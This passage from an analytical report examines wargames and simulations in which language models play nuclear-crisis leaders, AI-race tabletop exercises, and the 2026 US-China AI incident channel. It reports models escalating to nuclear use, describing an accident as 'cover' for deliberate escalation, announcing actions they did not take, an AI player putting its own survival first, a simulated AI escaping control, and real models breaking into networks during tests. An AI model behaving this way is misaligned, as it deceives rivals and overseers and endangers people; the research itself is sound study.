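The members of the imaginary teams gave short statements and rarely disagreed. This "farcical harmony" persisted when the researchers told the models to make them discuss their differences. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the teams' choices. This is a serious weakness, since a wargame is partly meant to show how different people handle the same problem.

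Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games played only by language models provide data about the models, not about people. They consider the debrief essential because players can explain what they noticed, what they discounted and how the group influenced them. A model can also explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. Panda and Reddie would use models to write scenarios and injects, to help players think through an adversary's options, and to search the notes afterwards. League and Dawson accept most of this but think the models' own decisions also deserve study, because governments may soon take advice from models.

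Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

### Escalation and inconsistency in the 2024 studies

Much of the concern about AI players goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Every day, the copies could send messages and choose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations: after an invasion, after a cyberattack, and with no initial conflict.

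Most of the models escalated even when nothing had provoked them. All showed sudden escalation that was hard to predict, arms races were common, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. Some models justified their actions by citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Rivera and colleagues warned that the details of the models' instructions probably affected these results, and later studies have borne this out.

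Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) also used the Taiwan game to test whether a model would give the same advice twice, in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They removed the list of options and asked five models to write their own recommendations, putting each question to them 20 times. They compared the answers using a computer measure of difference in meaning, which gives 0 for identical texts. In trials, replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08 on average and changing the meaning scored 0.37, so the researchers treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference.

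All five models gave advice that differed in substance from one run to the next. Shrivastava and colleagues then turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than the randomness had. An official who consulted such a model once would not know whether rewording the question would have changed the advice.

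### Signals and accidents between newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested signalling in 21 games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On every turn, each model announced its intended action and then chose its actual one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

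The announcements matched the actions in about 70% of cases. At low levels of escalation, 84% of Claude's actions matched its announcements, but at middle levels 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and at high levels 60% were. Its opponents could see its last five turns but did not adapt. Gemini's announcements matched its actions only half the time.

Payne calls much of this deception, but an announcement could not mislead the opponent about the action it accompanied, because both sides committed to their moves at the same time and saw each other's announcements only afterwards. An announcement could only build a reputation that might mislead the opponent later, and the only penalty for a false one was damage to that reputation. The game therefore tests whether models use past behaviour to predict a rival better than it tests whether they rely on what the rival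 has just said.

The treatment of accidents was more original. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the software had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, and it could either explain this in a public statement or let the opponent think it had meant to escalate.

Some models described an advantage in staying silent about an accident. Claude wrote in one game that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", because its opponent would see a single planned escalation. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident might make it look willing to act unpredictably. Participants in the dialogues have mostly considered a government that wants to explain an accident but cannot convince anyone. A government trying to look tough might prefer its rival to think the accident was intended.

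Accidents also changed how some games ended. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but it twice chose an extreme action just below that level, and the software raised both actions to all-out war. In one case the model had described its strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets. Its opponent could not have known that the larger attack was an accident.

### Models, instructions and rules

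Payne's most widely reported result was that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. The count includes every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of the actions ranked above that are only threats, so the share of games in which any player used a nuclear weapon may be somewhat lower. That share would still be extraordinarily high compared with any real crisis.

The rules encouraged it. In simplified form, if the two sides choose actions with escalation values a and b, the first side's gain in territory is

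k(a − b)

where k is positive. Whatever the opponent does, a higher value of a brings more territory, and a big enough lead wins the game. The full rules add military losses and reduce the effect of some threats, but concessions still lose ground. It is less surprising, then, that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making one. Some of the instructions pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, the model learned that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

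League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, left such instructions out. Their AI players governed two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. In the first version, the countries conducted some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one country, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the two still found a way out of the crisis. Then League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players began to use nuclear weapons.

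They ran each version only a few times. Their game also had no prescribed goals and no menu of moves, unlike Payne's, which had both, so they cannot say which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately.

Another study shows how much the wording of instructions can matter. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, and the instructions said the leadership expected to win. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. With the English prompt, telling it to reason in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave 37%. Touchent did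 not test Chinese, which would be more relevant to a crisis over Taiwan.

Five of the nine models launched in most runs, regardless of the language. This could reflect recklessness, but it could also reflect a correct reading of the game, since launching was the winning move.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. The benchmark had no winning move. In the crisis questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, although nuclear threats were much more common. GPT-5.2 was also tested in Payne's and Touchent's studies, and its behaviour varied widely across the three studies.

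| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Advise a country that is certain to win if it launches | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Avoid losing to a nuclear rival before time runs out | Reached the level of nuclear use or beyond in all eight games |
| Payne, without a deadline | Face a nuclear rival for up to 40 turns | Reached that level in one of six games |
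| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis, with no score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The three studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the same model produced all these results, so the games' rules and goals are the most likely explanation for the very high rates of nuclear use. Panda and Reddie blame the models' training texts, which contain far more about threats and deterrence than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Those texts may well influence what a model does once a game calls for toughness, but they cannot by themselves explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently from one game to another.

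Escalation still depends on the model. Under identical rules, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of one of Payne's scenarios without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini escalated quickly. In the benchmark, the share of crisis answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The share also varied with the country the model was advising, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike changed a model's rate by at most about eight percentage points.

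Jensen and colleagues also found the models unreliable. When asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The response options did not include sending private signals or consulting allies, which a real government would probably try first. The study also had no human answers for comparison.

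### What an exercise can prove about a real crisis

In 1983 an American wargame called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Rautenbach credits it with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that a nuclear war could be kept under control. Like RAND's game, it was a single game, so it could show that a limited nuclear war might spread but not how likely that was.

Randomly assigning players, as CSIS and the Stanford group did, allows a stronger conclusion. If the groups are large enough and one is bolder than the other, the most likely cause is the difference in what the organisers told them. The game can measure the size of that effect correctly even if it is unrealistic in other ways. Suppose that 50% of players attack when they understand a rival's AI and 70% when they do not, but that the figures for real officials, who could get people killed, would be 30% and 50%.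 The game would still give the correct 20-point difference, despite overstating how often officials would attack. The difference would be wrong if fear of causing deaths had a stronger effect on officials who did not understand the rival's AI.

Nobody knows how large the effect of fear is, or its direction in every case. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and players in a conference room have much less to fear. League and Dawson add that wargames give people a strong bias towards action, because they have come to play.

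Repeating a game reduces the influence of chance. If players attack in half of 100 independent games, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and with 10,000 games it falls to one. But if the scenario makes players 20 percentage points more likely to attack, that bias will be present in all 10,000 games. Repeating a game with one language model also repeats that model's biases, so League and Dawson want researchers to compare models with one another, with people, with historical cases and with mathematically optimal play.

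Scripts create a similar trade-off. Purple State behaved the same way towards every player, which made the two groups comparable. But because it attacked no matter what Green did, the players could not find out whether restraint would have worked.

CSIS suggests opening its game to the general public and comparing their perceptions with those of experts, who "tend to get things wrong". If novices reacted to an unfamiliar AI as experts do, researchers could recruit thousands of them and measure the effect much more precisely. If they reacted differently, games with students would be a poor guide to what officials might do, though experts such as retired colonels may not behave like a president either.

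A finding is somewhat more credible when different methods agree on it. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that AI simulations and tabletop exercises both suggested that nuclear use is most plausible when the stakes are critical but a state's existence is not in danger. Such agreement is stronger evidence when different people design the simulations and the exercises, because a single designer may build the same assumptions into both.

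The choice of players is the more basic problem for relations between Washington and Beijing. The Stanford group acknowledges that its sample leans towards an American perspective, and CSIS would like more players from outside the United States. In both studies the organisers wrote the rival's moves in advance. If Chinese officials or scholars played China's side, the games could show whether they understood American signals as the Americans intended.

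## Exercises on the race to advanced AI

Another group of exercises simulates a crisis over AI itself, unlike the games described so far, in which the crisis was about territory and AI was a weapon, an adviser or a player. Each country fears that the other will build a far more capable system first, so it has to interpret the other's research budgets, chip policies and company announcements as well as its ships and missiles.

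### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a role-play with no fixed rules. Its designers wrote the first structured version over five days in late summer 2019 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and held a second workshop there in February 2020. Players form four or more teams, some running governments and others technology companies. One game had teams for the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent.

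On each turn, a team divides its limited resources between making AI more capable and making it safer. It also decides what to do about the other teams, openly or in secret. A moderator works out the consequences, partly by rolling dice. Teams develop new AI systems by following a "technology tree", a chart of which breakthroughs a team needs before it can attempt others.

Government promises are harder to interpret because companies have their own teams. If Washington promises restraint and Alphabet keeps training a bigger model, Beijing has to decide whether the company ignored the government or the government never meant its promise.

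Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) analysed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They relied on what facilitators noticed while running the games, so their evidence depends on memory and probably favours the most dramatic sessions. Gruetzemacher also moderates the game.

Teams raced one another, kept their work secret and broke agreements. Some teams that had fallen behind attacked the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that a company's interests are hard to align with its government's.

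The attacks by runners-up resemble the case that worries Patell and Guest, in which a rival strikes because it fears what the leader will soon be able to do. The leader in such a case may have sent no hostile signal, since being ahead is enough to frighten the others.

Secrecy makes this worse. In one game, the player running China put large resources into secret moves from the start. China had bad dice rolls in the first two rounds, but the investment kept producing benefits and gave it a powerful advantage in cyber operations. Teams that know this can happen have reason to suspect every other team, including one that is hiding nothing.

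TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. By the middle of the game, no team was spending anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

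### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's exercises are shorter and have no opposing teams. The players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise an American president on national security. A simulated national security adviser leads them through a crisis. They discuss options prepared by their staffs and recommend a response. Girven, writing for RAND's AGI centre in October 2025, counted 52 two-hour sessions and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. The centre had nine scenarios by then. It now says on RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page that it has run hundreds of simulations.

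Six of the sessions used a scenario about a race, which *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China's leadership has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

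The players had to judge two claims they could not check. China's deadline implied that AGI was a year away, and the American company, which wanted help from the government, said that AGI had arrived. The players also debated whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and their views on this largely determined what they recommended. Those who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

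China's leaders therefore could not predict the American response from their own programme alone, because that response would also depend on which group was advising the president. The players who saw a first-mover advantage also wanted to act faster than the US government's normal procedures allow, which would leave less time to ask Beijing what it intended.

How the Americans learn of the programme also matters. Girven says China "announces" it, whereas Predd and colleagues describe intelligence reports of a decision. A public announcement could be a signal, perhaps meant to attract engineers or show resolve. A secret decision that spies discover is not a signal, but the Americans might respond as if it were a threat.

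Many players recommended more investment and looser energy regulation for American AI companies. This is a reasonable way to avoid falling behind, but it would look to Beijing much like the Chinese programme that had alarmed the players.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of another RAND scenario, in which rogue AI agents rather than a foreign rival carry out a cyberattack. Before retaliating against another country, a government would have to establish whether anyone had ordered the attack.

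### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting non-profit that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has run a four-hour exercise more than 30 times, usually for 8 to 14 people. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and is running its own copy.

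Most games end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to the project, every game has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war. Governments sometimes do almost nothing and lose power to the leading company.

One player represents the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes taking this role in a game where each 30-minute round covered a few months. Dice rolls determined the AI's values, and Adler's AI had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The human players could not be sure of this, so they had to interpret the intentions of both the rival government and their own AI.

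Two versions of the exercise show how much the success of a proposal to pause AI development depends on who makes it. In one, a US government that was unusually worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China wanted a pause but the US government did not, and the AIs won easily.

A participant in both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had far more computing power, so if talks failed it could carry on and probably win the race. China was therefore willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the game where China wanted the pause, it had little to offer the leading country, which was not afraid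 of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, thought China could have played more aggressively, although the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

These were single games, but they suggest that a sincere offer can fail even when the other side understands it perfectly.

### Who plays China

None of the published accounts of these exercises describes a Chinese delegation. Westerners usually played China in Intelligence Rising, and the AI Futures Project's list of past participants is overwhelmingly American. Nobody played China in RAND's Two Moonshots, because China's programme was scripted.

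The American government seems to have run a similar exercise. Jake Sullivan told TIME that he began planning for AGI in 2022 with officials from across the government. They gamed out American and Chinese moves in the White House Situation Room "to see how the race might unfold". The results are classified.

Allied governments have also taken part in exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office hosted in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players'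 own government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

These exercises can help allies prepare, but they cannot correct a Western misunderstanding of China. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese observers think Washington proposes talks and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure when its lead is large. They also ask why the United States, if it is truly worried about frontier AI, does not first regulate its own companies. A Western player who assumes that Beijing would welcome an American safety proposal will not raise these objections.

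### Signals about AI development

A rival can interpret each of the main moves in an AI race in more than one way.

| Move | What the sender may intend | What a rival may suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing development | To reduce a danger to everyone | To preserve a lead, or to hide secret work |
| Building data centres | To serve paying customers | To train a system that would dominate everyone else |
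| Restricting chip exports | To keep chips away from a rival's military | To hold back the rival's whole economy, or prepare for a conflict |
| Publishing safety tests | To show that it is acting responsibly | To advertise what its model can do, or distract from a worse one |
| Warning about a dangerous model | To persuade others to take precautions | To frighten the rival into stopping, or to make a veiled threat |

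A data centre can run a customer-service chatbot and train a military model on the same day. Building one is a sunk cost, so it shows that the owner is serious about AI but not what they want it for.

Export controls are hard to present as reassurance because they deliberately hurt the other side. American officials may think a narrow ban shows restraint compared with a total one, but a Chinese official who sees only the tightening may expect the total ban next. In the Paris game, the moderator introduced the link between the ban and an invasion, so the game does not show that Chinese leaders would react this way.

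A warning has to reveal enough to be believed, but the details might help the other side build the same thing. The European officials faced a similar choice when they discussed whether to share information about the attacks only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. The sender may also be unsure what has happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. If Washington had warned Beijing at that point, it might have been warning the government it suspected of interfering.

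### Why a believable pause may not be enough

Of everything on the list, a pause is most clearly an attempt to reassure, and it has moved from games into policy debate. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged American and Chinese officials to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development.

Whether one country's pause would persuade the other to follow depends on what each thinks it would gain by racing. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma. The two countries would grow most if they cooperated, but each does better by acting selfishly, so they end up sabotaging each other.

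A simpler game about pausing, with invented numbers, works in a similar way. The table gives Red's payoff.

| | Blue pauses | Blue races |
|---|---|---|
| **Red pauses** | 6 | 0 |
| **Red races** | 8 | 3 |

Red does better by racing, whatever Blue does. Better signals would not change this, because even if Blue could prove that it had paused, Red would race and get a payoff of 8 instead of 6.

Now suppose Red becomes convinced that racing is dangerous, and that whenever either country races, the risk of catastrophe costs Red 4 on average. Red's payoff stays at 6 if both pause, but falls to 4 if it races alone, −1 if both race and −4 if it pauses alone. If q is the probability that Blue has really paused, Red should pause when

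6q − 4(1 − q) ≥ 4q − (1 − q)

which means when q is at least 0.6. Red now wants to pause if Blue does, so it matters a great deal whether Red believes Blue.

This fits the split among RAND's players, in which those most worried about safety were the ones prepared to make a deal with China. It also suggests that a government hoping for a joint pause might need to convince its rival of the danger before trying to prove its own restraint. But the rival has reason to suspect a warning from the country in the lead.

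### An announced pause and the five assumptions

Suppose Washington announces that American companies will stop training their most capable models for six months. Beijing would first have to judge whether the pause was voluntary. A company might have stopped anyway because it was short of electricity or a training run had failed, and Washington might be presenting the delay as restraint. If a company secretly continued training, Beijing would also have to work out whether Washington knew.

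Beijing might not notice the pause without the announcement, because the data centres would still use power and serve customers, and researchers would still go to work. A missile withdrawn from a base leaves an empty launcher, but a satellite picture of a paused data centre might look the same as one taken a month earlier.

The two governments could also disagree about how much the United States would give up by pausing. If China carries on during the six-month pause, a 12-month American lead would shrink to six months, while a three-month lead would leave China three months ahead. Washington might believe its lead is three months and consider the pause a great sacrifice, while Beijing believes the lead is 12 months and sees a gesture from a country comfortably ahead. American companies would have trouble proving that their lead was small without revealing what their best systems could do.

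Washington and Beijing may also disagree about what would break the pause. Washington might think that improving an existing model was allowed, while Beijing considered it further development. If China spent the six months building data centres without training anything, it might say it had respected the pause, while Americans might say it had exploited it. In the European exercises, officials lacked agreed thresholds even within their own governments and spent time debating whether they were in a crisis, which suggests how hard it would be for two rival governments to agree on what counts as a breach.

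Suppose Chinese intelligence detects a burst of activity at an American data centre in the third month, and Washington explains that a company was testing an old model for dangerous behaviour. If superintelligence is nine months away, as at the start of the AI Futures game, a two-month inquiry would use up more than a fifth of the remaining time. Washington may also be passing on the company's account to Beijing without knowing whether it is true. Shamir and colleagues found that governments without their own means of testing a model had to rely on its developer's account of the risks.

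### The designers' own views of AI

The most serious objection to these exercises is that their designers decide in advance how AI will progress. TIME notes that the people behind Intelligence Rising expect extremely powerful AI within a few years and think it is highly likely to be dangerous, and that the rules reflect these views. In the AI Futures game that Adler played, AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and players could only decide how to respond. A player who thought that progress would stall, or that being first would bring no lasting advantage, could not be proved right in the game.

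The exercises and the forecasts also support each other less than they seem to. The AI Futures Project says that more than a dozen earlier exercises informed *AI 2027*, which is now the starting point for the project's exercises. If both show a dangerous race, they are not independent evidence of one. The project also thanks Matt Chessen, who co-wrote RAND's Two Moonshots report, for reviewing drafts of the scenario, so even exercises from different organisations may share some assumptions.

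The designers usually reply that they are not trying to predict the future. TIME reports that the creators of Intelligence Rising readily admit it is a flawed tool for prediction. Gruetzemacher wants players to leave "with a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The AI Futures Project claims a little more. It chose April 2027 as the last point in its scenario that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction, but it also offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

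This is a good defence of the exercises as training, since officials can learn from a fire drill without expecting a fire. It is a weaker defence when organisers draw conclusions about the world from what players did. A game meant to communicate urgency is likely to produce urgent-sounding lessons, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues present their lessons as insights into AI governance.

Some of the games' built-in assumptions have also held up better than others. The expectation of rapid progress looks much stronger at the end of 2026 than it did when these games began. It is still uncertain whether the winner of a race could dominate everyone else or would lose control of its own AI, and these two assumptions do most to make a rival's lead frightening. Organisers could vary them separately, telling some groups that a lead would last for years and others that rivals would catch up within months.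 If players attacked the leader in both cases, organisers could attribute the attacks more to how people behave in a race and less to the rules.

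## The AI incident channel agreed in 2026

Players in the race exercises often had to guess what had gone wrong inside another country's AI companies. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an official channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had proposed similar arrangements. The two governments have disclosed very little about how the channel will work.

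### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi Jinping to open an official dialogue on AI, two years after the unproductive meeting in Geneva. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the summit had given AI a more pragmatic place in US-China relations. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford's DigiChina, was warier and discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

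In August, Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, took part in the Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing that MLex reported. Chinese officials could hear American ideas on AI and trade there without having to negotiate. The official talks a month later also covered both subjects, but this is only weak evidence that the August meeting helped to prepare them, because these were the obvious subjects for the two countries to discuss that summer.

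The first official exchange took place in New York a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at the offices of JPMorgan Chase. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the purpose was "moving from opaque to more transparency". CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) presented the talks as preparation for possible agreements at the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them in the customary words "candid, in-depth and constructive".

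According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round. One clear advantage over Geneva is that Bessent and He meet regularly and can take a proposal straight to their leaders. But neither would normally deal with a drone that had fired on a ship. A quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks, and at the summit Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months.

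Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Both governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and a standing AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, to advance the dialogue. The two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A week later, the dialogue's November round had not yet taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents' agreement on military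 AI in Shenzhen does not show that their officials held a separate round that month, or that anyone settled how the channel would work.

### Two texts and no definition

The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As Lonergan quotes it, the two countries will establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI". The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

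"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, so the difference is probably only branding. It could still confuse people using the channel. A Chinese official who understood the term as researchers usually do might conclude that a malfunctioning patrol drone was not an SI incident and therefore not report it.

AI is seventh on Xinhua's list of eight results. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, calls the Chinese statement "light on details". Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, also spoke of jointly preventing the misuse of AI, and *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (Guangming Online, 2026) links this promise to the new dialogue. The mention of misuse suggests a concern with criminals and terrorists, whereas Bessent has talked mainly about each country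 warning the other of its own accidents.

Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an American drone fired on a Chinese patrol boat by mistake, that would be both an AI incident and a military crisis. Neither text specifies which line Washington should use. If it used both, the Treasury and the Pentagon would have to give the same account, but in the first hour they might not know the same facts.

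### What a working channel needs

A telephone number is the easy part of an incident channel. The officials designing this one have at least six other things to settle.

| Requirement | What officials have to decide | What was public by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which events count as AI incidents | The texts use the term without defining it |
| Alert threshold | How serious an incident must be before a government reports it | Bessent has referred to "serious incidents" |
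| Staff | Who answers, and whom they can wake | Nothing |
| Message format | What every alert should contain | Neither text mentions one |
| Duty to reply | How soon the receiver must respond, and with what | Nothing |
| Checking claims | What evidence the sender will provide | Lonergan finds no verification mechanism |

It is hard to define which incidents should be reported. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. Such a break-in would surely count if the network belonged to a Chinese bank. It is less clear whether Beijing should hear about one that affected only an American company, although the same model might break into a Chinese bank next time. The Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries showed that the two countries also disagree about what "loss of control" means.

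Lonergan adds that China thinks about AI risks partly in terms of the security of the Communist Party. Beijing might therefore consider it a serious incident if an American chatbot spread damaging claims about Chinese leaders, but Washington would be very unlikely to agree to send an alert about political speech.

One way to avoid these disputes is to define an incident by its possible effects on the other country and establish the cause later. Governments did this for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, when the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days and workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Under a 1986 convention, to which the United States and China both belong, a state must notify others when a release of radioactive material could cross a border and affect them. The convention also lists what the notice should contain, such as the time, place, assumed cause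 and expected spread.

An AI alert could follow a similar list. The sender would state what the system is, where it is operating, whether it is still running and what the sender is doing to stop it. The sender would separate what it knows from what it assumes, because an early guess that proves wrong may look like a lie. It would also say when the next message will come, so that a two-hour silence does not cause needless alarm.

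The receiver has to answer. An immediate acknowledgement need only confirm that the message has arrived, and it should not commit the receiver to accepting the explanation. A fuller reply can wait for someone with authority. But if the person on duty can't reach a military commander, a prompt acknowledgement will not stop the commander from shooting back.

### Why short alerts may be enough at first

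A government will send an alert only if it expects the benefit to exceed the cost of admitting the problem. Let p be the chance that the rival would otherwise mistake the incident for an attack, r the share of those mistakes that an alert would prevent, and L the damage that such a mistake would do. If sending the alert costs c in embarrassment and lost secrets, the government should send it when

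p × r × L > c

Suppose a mistake would do 1,000 units of damage. A detailed report would prevent 80% of mistakes but do 100 units of harm by showing a rival how the system fails, so the government would send it only if the chance of a mistake was above 12.5%. A short alert with the time, the place and a promise of more information might prevent only 40% of mistakes, but if it did 10 units of harm, the government would send it whenever the chance was above 2.5%.

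An incident with a 5% chance of causing a crisis would therefore produce a short alert but no detailed report. If the rules required full disclosure every time, the rival would hear nothing. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it makes sense to start with limited sharing and let governments add detail when the danger is greater.

The same reasoning favours starting with incidents that frighten both countries, such as a company's AI escaping its test environment or a criminal group using a stolen model. Neither military would have to reveal much. But the channel might never go further. The US-China nuclear dialogue also began with modest ambitions, and after 15 years Beijing still had no wish to turn it into official talks.

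### Four ideas for the design

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has proposed a model based on the two countries' 1998 military maritime agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to review dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. An AI version would suit problems that take weeks to understand. Engineers could explain why a system had failed once tensions had eased, and officials could ask why an earlier alert had been so slow. But it would be less useful on the day of the incident, and China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

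Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), all members of the Institute for Security and Technology, put more weight on routine contact. Their main argument is the title of their paper, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. When they wrote on 25 September, the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but American officials had announced plans for an incident line. The institute also works on the equipment through CATALINK, a project to build a global communications system resilient enough to use in a conflict.

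CNAS's proposed warning that an uncrewed craft is out of control would bypass Washington and Beijing. It would reach a nearby captain faster than a message relayed from one ship to another through both capitals. It would not help with an AI agent loose in a computer network, because there would be no nearby captain to warn.

Lonergan treats the agreement as a confidence-building measure. It is not arms control, since it does not restrain either country's AI, change the balance between them or include any means of enforcement. Judged by Lonergan's standard, the channel could succeed even if the AI race continued at full speed, but it could fail if nobody used it, even if both governments praised it.

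Unofficial experts are still trying to influence the channel's design. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on a Brookings discussion of the subject in early October, two weeks after the summit. The governments have agreed to build the channel but have not yet said how, so the people who ran scenarios in Dubai and Munich have an unusually specific task. The governments might use a well-written list of incidents or a draft message form from them.

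### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

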